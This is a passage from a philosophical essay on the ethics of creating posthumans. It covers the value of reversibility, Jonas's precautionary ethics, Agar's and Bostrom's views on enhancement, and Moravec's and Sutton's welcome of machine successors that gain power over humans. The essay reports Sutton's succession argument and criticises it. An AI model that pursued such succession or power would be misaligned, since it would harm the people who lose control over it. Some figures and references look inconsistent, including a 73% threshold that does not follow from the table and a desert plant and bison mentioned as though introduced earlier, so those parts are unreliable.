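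A precautionary principle can also account for how permanent the harm would be. A regulator might demand very little evidence before restricting a release that nobody could reverse, and much more before restricting one that its makers could reverse in a week.

### The value of being able to go back

Suppose that making a certain posthuman is equally likely to turn out well, with a value of +10, or badly, with a value of −30, and that not making it has a value of 0. Making it then has an expected value of −10. If people could undo the bad outcome and return its value to 0, the expected value would be +5. The numbers are arbitrary, but in this example the better choice depends on whether people can undo a bad outcome.

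| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never make it | | 0 |
| Make it, with no way back | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−30) | −10 |
| Make it, and undo a bad outcome at a cost of 2 | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−2) | +4 |
| First learn the outcome from free and harmless research | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 | +5 |

The chances are the same in every row, but making the posthuman is a bad gamble if nobody can undo the result and a good one if people certainly can. If trying to undo it lowers the payoff by 2 and may fail, the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 73%.

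The last row illustrates what economists call quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Without the research, the best choice is never to make the posthuman, which is worth 0, so the chance to learn first is worth 5. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974 to analyse decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) explains that someone who ignores the chance of learning more will undervalue preservation. Arrow and Fisher didn't conclude that irreversible actions are always wrong, since the benefits may still exceed the costs.

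Their argument assumes that the information will arrive whether or not anyone goes ahead. Roden instead assumes that people can learn about posthumans only by making some. Fisher and Hanemann agree that such an assumption strengthens the case for some development. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil under the sea off California. This is probably the best economic argument for Roden's position.

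But Fisher and Hanemann also ask whether development is the only source of information, and how much development is necessary. They think research can often provide the information instead. For instance, biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the land where they grow. People can likewise learn much of what they want to know about posthumans without creating any, including whether an industrial plant can run without deliveries. Only learning what a posthuman's life is like seems to require creating one, and one might be enough.

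### Whether people could undo a disconnection

Disconnection is not by definition irreversible. Like the bison in the reserve, a posthuman could be independent and still under human control, and it might even rejoin the human network. But once a system has disconnected, humans can no longer stop it by withholding what it needs, which is one of the easiest ways to stop a system.

Undoing a disconnection could also be wrong. If the desert plant had no experiences, switching it off would cost its owners only money. But suppose a laboratory made a thousand posthumans who could suffer and enjoy their lives, and then discovered that their existence was bad for humans. The laboratory might have to kill or imprison them to undo its decision. The moral harm of doing so might be far greater than 2, and perhaps greater than the harm it would prevent. This is a particular problem for Roden, who hopes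 to make it possible to discover that posthuman lives are valuable, because that discovery would be a strong reason not to end them.

A confined trial would avoid part of this problem by creating fewer posthumans and keeping them dependent on supplies. With the values in the table, a trial that cost nothing and reliably revealed the outcome would be worthwhile if a bad posthuman had at most a one-in-three chance of escaping permanently. If a bad outcome were worth −3,000 instead of −30, the highest acceptable chance would be one in 300.

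People might also learn less from the trial than they hoped. A being that depends on its keepers may behave differently once it disconnects. In the 1940s the zoologist Rudolf Schenkel described captive wolves competing for rank, and many people came to believe that wild packs were organized this way. Field researchers later found that most wild packs are parents with their young. People would also learn mainly about the type of posthuman in the trial. Observing a mining plant, for example, would reveal very little about people who think without sentences.

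Partial cases could provide better evidence about what posthuman life is like. A volunteer who learned to think without sentences but could still speak might describe the experience. But she might not be a reliable judge of whether the change was good. Blackford (2021) points out in *Destiny and Desire* that radical enhancement would alter the standards by which people later judged it. If she said her new life was wonderful, she might have discovered something valuable or might only have come to want what that life offered.

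If she could change back, asking her again afterwards would give better evidence. Blackford finds it plausible that people can only decide by their present values, although those values include some openness to change. He sees some reason to proceed gradually, even for people who would like radical enhancement to shape the human future.

### Jonas on gambling with humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas started from a premise much like Roden's but reached the opposite conclusion. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that people's power to act had outgrown their power to foresee the results. Roden treats this ignorance as a reason to find out, but Jonas wrote that in these circumstances "ignorance of the ultimate implications becomes itself a reason for responsible restraint".

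Jonas thought that earlier ethics gave no adequate guidance about the distant future. Kant's test is whether everyone could act on a principle without contradiction, but there is no contradiction in one generation living well at the cost of humanity's later extinction. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, addressed mainly to governments, to act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He also doubted that people had the right to redesign their descendants. He asked who would choose the design, by what standards, and what right anyone had to experiment on future people.

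In a later book, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he held that nobody may ever stake the existence or essence of humanity on the outcome of an action. If he was right, the calculations above are mistaken when a bad outcome means human extinction, because they assume that a large enough benefit could justify risking it.

Jonas's rule forbids much less than the strict precautionary principle, since few decisions put everyone at risk. But it gives no guidance when every option puts everyone at risk. If a research programme might prevent a deadly pandemic but might also cause one, people will still have to compare the probabilities.

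The rule's requirement to preserve humanity's essence is also harder to apply than its requirement to preserve humanity's existence. A government can tell whether people have died out, but it would need a further standard to decide whether people with gills were living a "genuine" human life. Jonas admitted that he couldn't give such standards a secure basis. He thought science had undermined belief in objective values, and wondered whether an adequate ethics was possible without a sense of the sacred.

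### Agar and Bostrom on human values

Nicholas Agar and Nick Bostrom use "posthuman" mainly for greatly enhanced people, many of whom would still be human in Roden's sense. Agar opposes radical enhancement, which he defines in *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010) as raising human abilities far beyond what is currently possible, but he supports smaller improvements. Becoming as fast as today's best sprinters would be moderate enhancement, while running like a cheetah would be radical. Bronstein notes in *Book review* (2010) that Agar had earlier defended parents who enhance their future children, as long as this enriches the children's life plans and doesn't constrain them.

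Agar's argument against radical enhancement, the subject of Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), is roughly:

1. Some experiences are valuable for members of one species but not for members of another.
2. Radical enhancement would produce beings for whom many valuable human experiences had lost their value.
3. People have good reason to care about those experiences.
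4. They therefore have a reason to refuse radical enhancement.

Suppose a mother enjoys teaching her son chess. If an enhancement let her see the outcome of every game at a glance, both the game and the lessons might bore her. She can reasonably refuse it even if she would be glad of it afterwards. Agar doesn't have to show that posthuman lives would be bad, so his argument largely avoids Roden's impasse.

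Its weakness is that human values also give people reasons to change. Buchanan points out that people can judge parts of their own nature to be bad, and someone who hates cruelty might want to make her descendants less capable of it. Blackford suggests that the desire to change may itself be part of our species' nature.

The argument also concerns what people should become, so by itself it gives no reason against creating separate posthumans. Agar partly fills this gap by arguing that humans and posthumans would be unlikely to coexist. According to Bronstein, Agar thinks the loss of *Homo sapiens* would be a tragedy.

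Bostrom also starts from human values. In his essay *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, he argues that some posthuman lives could be extremely worthwhile, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for people alive today. People already value health, understanding and the capacity to enjoy music and friendship, and he sees no reason why further gains in them should stop being valuable just above the present human maximum. He thinks a person whose abilities grew gradually could remain the same person.

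This is a plausible case for some enhancements, and Bostrom doesn't claim that all posthuman lives would be good. But the lives he chooses are easy to judge because they extend what people already enjoy, so his argument offers little help in judging the swarm that has no self.

What is good for each person could also be bad for people collectively. Jonas worried that if people lived much longer, there would be less room for children, who see the world with new eyes. A steady population of 8 billion has about 100 million births a year if people live 80 years on average, but would have only 10 million if they lived 800.

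### Welcoming successors

Some technologists would welcome posthumans even if they replaced us. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. He later wrote that we should help them as much as possible and step aside when we have nothing more to contribute.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on programs that learn from rewards, takes a similar view. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that either machines or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed us, for four reasons:

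1. No government or organization can impose a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will go on to create intelligence greater than ours.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton described the change as one of the great stages in the history of the universe, like the formation of stars. He said that living things reproduce without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can therefore improve it. His account of design hardly fits today's neural networks, whose makers train them without fully understanding the result.

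Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that Sutton made the same four points in a talk that September and told people to embrace the change. In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, he recommends meeting it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Sutton's reasons don't show that succession is inevitable. Governments that agreed on very little else still restricted CFCs, and the most intelligent people seldom hold the most power. Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good, and he accepts that it could turn out badly. People might still be able to influence when it happened and what the successors were like.

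Patel objected that calling the successors our offspring wouldn't settle how to feel about them. The Nazis were human, he said, but people would rightly worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and that humans shouldn't feel entitled to control the future just because they were here first. He is right that being here first gives nobody the right to plan the whole future, but people can object to machines killing or impoverishing them without claiming that right.

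Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable. If most people refused it, either their refusal would prevent it or it would go ahead against their will.
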